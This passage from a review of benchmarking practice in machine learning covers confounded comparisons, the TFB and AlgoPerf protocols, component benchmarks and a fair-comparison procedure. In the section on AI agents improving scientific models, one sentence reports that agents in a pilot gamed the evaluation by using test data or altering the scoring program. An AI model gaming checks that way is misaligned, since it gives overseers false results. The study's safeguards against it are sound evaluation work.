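Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model is trained to imitate written solutions, gave more consistent gains than reinforcement learning. OpenThinker scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on AIME'25, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for its starting model. This does not show that supervised fine-tuning is the better method, because OpenThinker was trained on solutions from DeepSeek's much stronger R1, while R1-Distill had already been trained on R1's solutions before reinforcement learning. A fair test would give both methods the same starting model and the same solutions.

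Checks like these need not be expensive. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods for language-model self-improvement, identifies seven problems, and small pilot experiments costing $2 exposed four of them. Measuring the noise, building the benchmark and testing on other kinds of problems took 13% of the total budget. One set of matched runs, done only to remove a confound, cost $415.

### Foundation models against specialised models

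When a general-purpose foundation model is compared with a model built for a single task, the two often differ in compute, training data and available information, as well as in design. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, August 2026) reviews 186 papers to assess whether language models can replace specialised models for tables, graphs, time series and six other kinds of data.

Rezaee checked the amount of training data, the compute and the information given to each side in the twelve comparisons most important to the review. Only four of the twelve controlled or reported compute, and fewer than four may have been fair in this respect, because reporting a difference does not remove it. Separately, four of the twelve gave one side information that the other lacked. We can't infer from these figures how common the problems are in the field, because Rezaee chose the comparisons for their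 importance to the argument and did the screening alone.

One of the unequal comparisons involved SimKGC, a language-based model that fills in missing facts in a database of linked entities. It outperformed several specialised models, but only SimKGC received written descriptions of the entities. Its success shows that the descriptions are useful, but not which model would perform best if all of them had the descriptions.

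In the strongest controlled test, Tan and colleagues took three time-series forecasters built around pretrained language models and removed or replaced the language model. On 13 datasets, the reduced versions were more accurate in most comparisons and trained and ran up to a thousand times faster. Forecasters that kept the language model's architecture but started from random weights also did at least as well as the pretrained ones. Pretraining on text therefore contributed little or nothing to these three forecasters. The result doesn't apply to foundation models that learn from time series directly, such as Chronos.

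Tabula-8B's developers reported that their language model beat specialised models on tabular data by 5 to 15 percentage points. Other researchers later trained the same base model to follow instructions, without showing it any tables, and it reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's average accuracy. This is only limited evidence against the reported gain, because if Tabula-8B's accuracy were 70%, the 7.8% shortfall would be 5.5 points, as large as the lower end of the claimed lead. The same researchers also found test data in Tabula-8B's training set, which is a more serious objection.

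Language models keep an advantage on tabular data with only a few labelled examples, because they can draw on what they learned in pretraining. As the number of examples grows, decision-tree methods overtake them and use much less compute. Correct comparisons can therefore favour different methods, depending on how many labelled examples they use.

### AI agents that improved more than the tuning

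*Automating ML for Science*, an October 2026 study, provides evidence that a thorough hyperparameter search would not eliminate most reported gains, although many of these retests might suggest that it would. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, from dead-tree detection to the design of RNA molecules. The agents are language models that can edit code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

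The researchers first reproduced each published result. Each agent then had 12 hours, eight processors, and access to the training and validation data but not the test set. A separate agent computed the test score, and another checked the record for cheating. In a pilot without these precautions, agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by using test data or altering the scoring program.

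At least one agent improved on every benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average improvement, at 10.4%. Two benchmarks account for more than half of that gain, and the average over the other 18 is 5.4%.

To find out how much tuning could explain, Zhong and colleagues repeated six of the tasks with the same agent and budget but let the agent change only hyperparameters, not the architecture or the loss. It could use random search or a more directed method. The table compares these results with the average of four unrestricted runs. Its last column shows whether the original researchers had tuned the published baseline.

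| Benchmark | Task | Unrestricted gain | Tuning-only gain | Baseline already tuned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT | Classifying astronomical events | 0.5% | 0.2% | Yes |
| DART-Eval | Predicting DNA accessibility | 6.1% | 2.7% | No |
| TIDMAD | Recovering dark-matter signals | 7.5% | 3.5% | No |
| CheMixHub | Predicting properties of mixtures | 11.6% | 1.4% | Yes |
| Mars-Bench | Finding features in images of Mars | 45.9% | 4.3% | Yes |
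| PFDelta | Calculating flows in power grids | 47.9% | 4.6% | Yes |

On average, tuning produced a gain of 2.8%, compared with 19.9% for the unrestricted agent. Tuning recovered nearly half of the agent's gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, the two benchmarks whose baselines nobody had tuned, but only about a tenth on the three with tuned baselines and large gains. With only six benchmarks, this pattern could be a coincidence, but it makes sense that tuning would help less where someone had already done it. The small share of the gain that tuning recovered overall is therefore no reason to skip tuning a baseline.

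The other gains also came mostly from familiar techniques rather than new scientific ideas. On Mars-Bench, the agent raised the detection score from 16.5 to 30.4 by replacing the object detector with a different standard one. The agents' most common changes included new learning-rate schedules, larger networks and different losses. Many of these belong to the training recipe but lie outside an ordinary hyperparameter search, so a new model whose developers made such changes could beat a fully tuned baseline even if its central idea contributed nothing.

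On PFDelta, the agent found a change specific to the problem in only two of its four runs. It added the error in the grid's power balance, which was also the evaluation metric, to the training loss. Those two runs improved the score by about 65%, and the other two by about 30%.

Zhong and colleagues did not equalise the compute used by the final models in this comparison. On CarbonGlobe, a forest-carbon benchmark, Opus combined 14 models that took about 49 processor-hours to train, compared with 4.5 for the baseline. The tuning-only search covered only the hyperparameters that the original code exposed, and each of its results appears to come from a single run. The study also did not compare Opus with human experts given the same time.

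### What distinguished the gains that held?

In the four older cases, the false gains came mainly from weak baselines, though each had a different weakness. The recommender baselines were poorly tuned, the contrastive loss was poorly implemented, the message-passing networks needed a second layer at the end, and U-Mamba's baseline needed residual connections. A longer search over the usual hyperparameters would have helped the recommender baselines but might never have fixed the other three. In the reinforcement-learning papers, the main problem was that the tests were so small that a few lucky answers or a good choice of temperature could look like progress.

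The size of a reported gain did not reliably predict whether it would hold up when retested. SpectralCF's reported 50% lead disappeared, and the reported doubling of accuracy in image similarity shrank to a few points at most. Mult-VAE's developers had claimed a gain of only about 3% over their best baseline, and part of it held. They had compared their model with strong non-neural methods, including SLIM, from the start. The optimizer Soap is a similar case because its developers had tuned the AdamW baseline.

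Most of the gains that survived retesting also appeared on more than one dataset. DeepScaleR improved on both years of AIME problems, GPS led on both image datasets, and MedNeXt beat the larger nnU-Net on four of six datasets. These cases can't show what share of all published gains would survive retesting, because researchers are more likely to retest claims they already doubt.

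## What do standard protocols fix, and what do they leave open?

Retests usually come after other researchers have built on a claim. A standard protocol can prevent some false gains earlier, because everyone trains and scores models under rules somebody else wrote. The table compares AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms, with three protocols for forecasting models. Here, a training algorithm means the optimizer, its settings and the learning-rate schedule, but not the model.

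| | Preprocessing and inputs | Tuning budget | Stopping rule | Test data | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSLib | Look-back not documented | The same settings for all models, or an undocumented search for each | – | 9 datasets; horizons not documented | – |
| BasicTS+ | Best of four look-backs from 96 to 720 | Published settings, then a grid search | – | 14 datasets; horizon of 336 for long-term forecasts | – |
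| TFB | Same splits and scaling; look-backs of 96, 336 and 512 on longer datasets | Published settings and up to 8 configurations | – | 25 multivariate datasets with four horizons each; 8,068 single series | – |
| AlgoPerf | Same data and model for every entry | 5 trials per task, or only what fits inside the timed run | Target score or time limit | 8 tasks and 6 altered versions, scored on validation data | 5, using the median |

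The rows for TSLib and BasicTS+ follow summaries by Brigato and colleagues (2025). A dash means that these summaries, or the implementation details in the TFB paper, contain no rule. TabArena, the tabular benchmark, allows 200 configurations per model, a much larger tuning budget than that of TFB or AlgoPerf.

BasicTS+ tuned each model so that it did at least as well as in its original paper, and TFB had a similar aim. This catches broken reimplementations, but a model whose original developers barely tuned it can meet this standard and still be poorly tuned.

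### How a method passes through TFB

Qiu and colleagues built TFB so that a researcher supplies only a forecasting method and a configuration file. The rest happens in a fixed order:

1. TFB loads a dataset in its common format and splits it by date into training, validation and test periods, in a ratio of 7:1:2 or 6:2:2.
2. The researcher connects the method through a short piece of code. It can be a neural network, a classical model such as ARIMA, or a model from another library such as TSLib.
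3. The researcher trains the method with different settings and keeps the best result. Qiu and colleagues tried up to eight sets of hyperparameters per method.
4. TFB moves the input window through the test period, makes a forecast at each position and averages the errors. It counts every window, including those in an incomplete last batch.
5. TFB records the settings along with the scores.

TFB still treats neural networks and classical models differently in the fourth step. It retrains classical models at each position on the data available by then, but trains neural networks only once because retraining them would take too long. Classical models therefore learn from more recent data. This is realistic, since ARIMA is quick enough to refit every day, but a win for ARIMA may come partly from the retraining.

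Including classical models changed some conclusions. On NASDAQ stock data, vector autoregression, a linear model that forecasts each channel from the past of all channels, had an error of 0.462, compared with 0.522 for the best of four newer models. But ordinary linear regression did much worse than PatchTST on Illness, with an error of 4.856 against 0.835.

The ranking can also depend on how researchers summarise the results. On 3,117 single series with strong seasonality, linear regression had the lowest error on 603 series and TimesNet on 314. But TimesNet had an average percentage error of 10.9, compared with 19.2 for linear regression. Someone forecasting one series might try linear regression first, while someone who needs to avoid large failures on thousands of series would prefer TimesNet.

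### How an entry passes through AlgoPerf

Dahl, Schneider and colleagues proposed AlgoPerf in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), arguing that progress had stalled because nobody had a convincing way to compare training algorithms. AlgoPerf measures how quickly an algorithm trains a given model to a target validation score. One of its eight tasks is to train the image classifier ResNet-50 to an error of 22.6% within 17.5 hours.

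Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, describe the first competition. A tuned entry went through these steps:

1. The team submitted code that updates the weights, stores the optimizer's state, selects training examples and sets the batch size. It also supplied a search space or a list of five configurations, which had to serve all tasks.
2. The organisers trained each model with five configurations and recorded how long the fastest one took to reach the target.
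3. They repeated this five times with different seeds and took the median of the five times. An entry that reached the target in fewer than three of the five repetitions failed the task.
4. They tested the entry on six altered tasks, such as a network with a different activation function, which they drew after the teams had submitted their code. An entry that failed an altered task also lost its result on the original.
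5. They compared the times with those of the fastest entry on each task. Taking more than four times as long counted as a failure.

A self-tuning entry got one run per seed instead of five, with a time limit three times as long. It could adjust its own settings during that run, but the time this took counted towards its result.

To calculate the score, the organisers take every factor τ from 1 to 4 and find the share of tasks that the entry finished within τ times the fastest entry's time. The score is the average of this share over the whole range. A task that took the entry r times as long as the fastest counts only from τ = r upwards, so it contributes

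(4 − r) / 3

to an average over the eight tasks. A failed task contributes nothing, and an entry that was fastest on every task would score 1.

The winner among the tuned entries, Distributed Shampoo, transforms the gradients of each weight matrix with further matrices. It took 2.4 times as long as the fastest entry on translation, which contributed 0.53, and failed the ResNet-50 task, which contributed 0. These are four of the eleven results, including the organisers' baseline, a variant of AdamW:

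| | Score | Average time saved against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed Shampoo | 0.778 | 28% |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 0.708 | 27% |
| Baseline | 0.571 | 0% |
| CASPR Adaptive | 0.472 | 24% |

The last column counts a missed target as if the entry had reached it at the time limit. CASPR Adaptive therefore looks almost as good as the winner in that column, although it had valid results on only four of the eight tasks.

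The gap between the first two entries depended on the altered tasks and on which other entries took part. Schedule-Free AdamW lost its result on a molecule task because it took about five times as long as CASPR Adaptive on the altered version. Kasimbeg and colleagues calculate that the top two would have scored 0.778 and 0.774 without the altered tasks. Based on their published times, Schedule-Free AdamW would have kept its molecule result and come first, by about 0.807 to 0.799, if CASPR Adaptive, which scored below the baseline, had not entered.

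Among the self-tuning entries, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, scoring 0.854 against 0.819 and training in about 8% less time. Under the rules for tuned entries, this self-tuning version would have scored 0.480, compared with 0.708 for the tuned version of the same algorithm. On the seven tasks that both it and the tuned baseline completed, the self-tuning version still took 10% less time, using one machine instead of the baseline's five in parallel.

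Requiring entrants to submit an algorithm with all its settings also shows whether its recommended defaults work. *How Far Away Are Truly Hyperparameter-Free Learning Algorithms?* tested methods meant to make learning-rate tuning unnecessary. With their other settings left at the published defaults, these methods did poorly on AlgoPerf.

Measuring time introduced a confound, because teams could use either PyTorch or JAX, and these software frameworks could run the same model at different speeds. One speech model at first ran twice as fast in PyTorch, which had an optimised routine for it. Without newer PyTorch features, by contrast, the gap between the frameworks could reach 60%, more than twice the time that Distributed Shampoo saved. The organisers rewrote their code until most of the differences were within 12%.

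### Benchmarks that change one component at a time

AlgoPerf and TFB rank complete methods, so they can't show which part of a winning method made the difference. Component benchmarks divide models into parts and test each part in combination with many versions of the others. The effect of normalisation, for instance, is the average of

error without normalisation − error with normalisation

over models that are otherwise the same. In the invented example with two models, normalisation lowers the error by 0.080 for the old one and 0.075 for the new one, so its average effect is 0.0775.

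In *TimeRecipe*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 experiments of this kind. They tested models with and without instance normalisation and the separation of trend from season, tried five input representations and three network types, and varied whether the network combined information along time or between channels. These choices produced over 100 models, including PatchTST, iTransformer and DLinear. They averaged each result over four seeds.

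Instance normalisation generally helped on the usual long-term forecasting datasets but made forecasts worse on the PEMS traffic data. The best way to handle channels also varied by dataset. The best models on Electricity resembled iTransformer, while the best models on the ETT datasets often used segments like PatchTST's but processed them with fully connected or recurrent layers.

According to the 2025 preprint, some new combination beat the best existing model in 92 of 102 scenarios (90%), and the average error fell by 5.4%. This is weaker evidence for new combinations than it seems. The preprint gives five existing models as examples of what the benchmark covers. If 100 models were equally good and only 5 of them were existing ones, a new model would come first 95% of the time by luck, which is more often than the preprint reports. The 5.4% is also subject to selection bias, because it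 compares the best of many results with the best of a few.

A better test is whether anyone can pick a good combination beforehand. Zhao and colleagues trained a program to predict the ranking from properties of the data, then used it to choose three models for a set of unemployment figures that was not in the benchmark. Two of the three beat PatchTST, the best existing model on that data, with errors of 0.090 and 0.095 against 0.099. The third had an error of 0.131. Trying all three and choosing by validation score would probably work well, but someone who tried only one might get the third model.

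*TSGym* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) divides the design of a forecasting model into 16 choices, including training settings such as the loss function, learning rate and number of epochs. The 16 choices give about 26 million possible combinations. To test one choice, the researchers fixed it and drew the others at random, then compared results at the top 25th percentile so that the many poor combinations did not dominate.

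Liang and colleagues found that normalisation helped on every long-term dataset they tested. This doesn't contradict the PEMS result, because they did not use the PEMS data. They also found that channel-independent models did better on all datasets except Traffic and Illness. However, switching to a channel-independent model usually makes the channels share weights as well as stopping the model from using other channels. Han and colleagues found large gains from sharing weights, so the result from Liang and colleagues is not good evidence that information from other channels is useless.

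An average over many combinations can also hide a component that works well in one architecture and badly in another. To show that a new layer improves a particular model, researchers still have to run that model with and without it.

### A model card for forecasters

Moretti and colleagues propose a less expensive remedy, a short form that developers would publish with each forecasting model. They call it a forecasting model card, and it asks for:

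- the length of the input window, how the model handles missing values, and whether it can forecast series that were not in the training data
- whether all channels share their weights, and which weights belong to single channels
- how the developers scaled or transformed the data, and whether the model receives calendar inputs or other extra variables
- which layers process the series along time, and how their cost grows with its length
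- which layers combine information across channels, if any, and how their cost grows with the number of channels

A card for TimeMixer would disclose its per-channel weights, and a card for iTransformer would list its calendar inputs. Readers would no longer have to search the code for either detail.

The card has no fields for the tuning budget, the stopping rule or the number of seeds, so two models with identical cards could still have had very different amounts of tuning. Listing a confound on the card also doesn't remove it. If a card shows that only the new model had calendar inputs, researchers still have to run the baseline with them.

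### Confounds that survive a shared protocol

TFB's limit of eight configurations is small enough to affect which method wins. In the earlier example, method A is steady and method B does well with only one configuration in ten. Eight random trials miss all of B's good configurations 43% of the time, which brings B's expected best score to 0.785, against 0.80 for A, so TFB would tend to favour A. With 200 trials, as in TabArena, B would almost certainly win. If the eight configurations also have to cover three look-backs, each look-back gets only two or three. TFB's implementation details also don't specify whether the best configuration is chosen by validation or test scores.

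AlgoPerf allows even fewer trials, but the limit is part of the test, because an algorithm that needs fifty trials is less useful. Neither the scoring nor the time limits count the tuning developers do before they enter. The top two entries each supplied a list of five configurations. A team with a large cluster could test thousands of configurations on the public tasks and submit the best five.

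The same loophole allows overfitting to the benchmark. The organisers cut the number of trials from 20 to 5 partly to reduce this risk, although the main reason was cost. The altered tasks are a more direct safeguard, because teams don't know which ones they will face. Kasimbeg and colleagues still recommend replacing them with one or two standard tasks, since the altered ones take a lot of work and hardly changed the ranking. But we can't tell from the ranking how many teams would have overfitted without them. Keeping one or two altered tasks would preserve some of that protection with less work.

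TFB gives every method the same scaled data but doesn't remove normalisation inside a model. PatchTST still has RevIN, which DLinear lacks, so a PatchTST win over DLinear on ETTh2 could come from RevIN in TFB, just as it could in any other table.

Forecasting protocols also differ in how far ahead models must forecast. BasicTS+ uses only a horizon of 336 for long-term forecasts. TFB reports four horizons, but its analysis of which models suit which data uses only 96. When Brigato and colleagues left out one horizon at a time in a test on six datasets, DLinear had the highest average error of the four models shown if the omitted horizon was 96, 192 or 720, and the lowest if it was 336. Two groups following different protocols could therefore reach opposite conclusions about DLinear.

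### Do shared rules favour the wrong methods?

Any fixed set-up gives an advantage to methods that happen to suit it. The 96-step look-back helped models that use other channels, and AlgoPerf's hardware has a similar effect. MLCommons' official results page, *Benchmark Suite Results*, specifies eight V100 processors with 16 gigabytes of memory each. An algorithm that needs more memory can't compete, even if it would be the fastest on newer machines.

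Researchers could avoid this by choosing rules that suit their own question, but that freedom also lets them favour their own method. Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking SOTA*, give the example of N-BEATS, a forecaster whose developers combined many networks. A later paper compared its method with a single N-BEATS network, citing fairness. Saqur and colleagues ask whether newer models that also combine several parts should be cut down in the same way. They don't suspect bad intent, but they want neutral third parties to write the rules.

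Neutral rules are better for deciding which method wins a public ranking, because nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. They are less suitable for testing a specific claim about a method. Someone who designs a forecaster for long inputs should be free to test it on long inputs, provided the baselines get them too. Also reporting results under the standard set-up would show how much the forecaster's advantage depends on input length.

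Compute is a more serious barrier. Scoring one tuned AlgoPerf entry took an average of 3,469 hours on the eight-processor machine, or nearly five months. The organisers paid for this, so a small group could enter without a cluster. But it can't practise on the tasks as much as a large company can, and both winning entries in the first competition came from teams that included Meta researchers.

Kasimbeg and colleagues propose replacing the six altered tasks with one or two standard ones and using three repetitions instead of five, which would reduce the runs per tuned entry from 350 to between 135 and 150. Cutting the number of tasks further is riskier. On a subset of three tasks that the designers had intended as a low-compute first round, Schedule-Free AdamW beat Distributed Shampoo by 0.842 to 0.785. By contrast, removing a single task from the full set of eight changed the winners in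 only one case.

### Judging forecasters by type of series

Even a strict protocol can test the wrong thing. Saqur and colleagues argue that the nine standard forecasting datasets consist mostly of series with strong, regular cycles, which simple models can predict well. Few of them contain abrupt shifts, random walks or changing volatility. They propose that researchers report results separately for each type of series, and that every paper on a deep-learning forecaster include classical baselines suited to the data.

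Their evidence for the second proposal comes from autoregression, which forecasts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones and dates from the middle of the last century. These are MSEs averaged over the four usual horizons:

| | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic autoregression | 0.395 | 0.339 | 0.357 | 0.255 |
| TimeMixer++, a 2025 network | 0.419 | 0.339 | 0.369 | 0.269 |
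| DLinear, as first published | 0.423 | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.267 |
| DLinear, as a later paper reported it | 0.461 | 0.563 | 0.404 | 0.354 |

Autoregression matches or beats TimeMixer++ on all four datasets. But Saqur and colleagues copied the TimeMixer++ scores instead of rerunning the model, so differences in look-back or tuning may explain some of the gap. The two DLinear rows show how large the effect of such differences can be. On every dataset, DLinear's error differs between the two papers by more than the gap between autoregression and TimeMixer++. The results are a good reason to include autoregression as a baseline, but they don't establish that it is the better model.

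Reporting results by type would help people who work with one kind of series, because an average can rank a model that is fairly good at everything above one that is excellent at their problem. But a benchmark of 14 datasets divided into six types has only two or three datasets per type, too few for any significance test. Six types would also give developers six chances to find one on which their model wins, so researchers should define the types before they see any scores. TFB makes this easier because it calculates trend, seasonality, shifts and other properties from the data by fixed formulas.

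### One fair comparison, step by step

The following procedure is for a team that wants to show that a new layer improves forecasts, but most of it applies to other fields.

1. **State the claim.** Write down whether the new model should win under one recipe, after tuning, or as people would use it, and which part of the model should get the credit.
2. **Choose the data and the scoring.** Fix the datasets, horizons, error measure and method of averaging before training anything. Count near-duplicates such as ETTh1 and ETTm1 as one dataset.
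3. **Choose the baselines.** Include the strongest recent model, a tuned linear regression or autoregression, and the new model without its new layer. This last baseline is the most important one for crediting the layer.
4. **List every other difference.** Fill in a model card for each model and add the loss, weight averaging and anything else in the recipe. Give the baselines whatever extras the new model has, or include each extra as an option in every search.
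5. **Set the search spaces and the budget.** Decide whether to equalise trials, time or compute. Let each model have its own learning rate and look-back, and make the ranges wide enough that the best values don't lie at the edge. Count preliminary experiments on the new model as part of its budget.
6. **Set the stopping rule.** Fix the maximum length of training, the patience and the validation score to monitor. Make each learning-rate schedule end when training does.
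7. **Run the searches.** Choose every configuration and checkpoint by validation score, without looking at the test set.
8. **Repeat the chosen configurations.** Use new seeds, and new test periods where the recording is long enough. With four models, eight datasets and one horizon, 25 trials each take 800 training runs, and five final runs each take another 160. If that is too many, use fewer datasets and make a narrower claim, but don't cut the tuning of the baselines alone.
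9. **Score every model on the same test windows.** Check that the number of windows is identical, then apply the statistical test planned at the start.
10. **Report the realised budget.** For each model, publish the number of trials that finished, failed or stopped early, the actual running time, the hardware, and the validation score of every configuration tried. The planned budget isn't enough, because searches with the same time limit can use very different amounts of time, as they did in the Orcetra audit.
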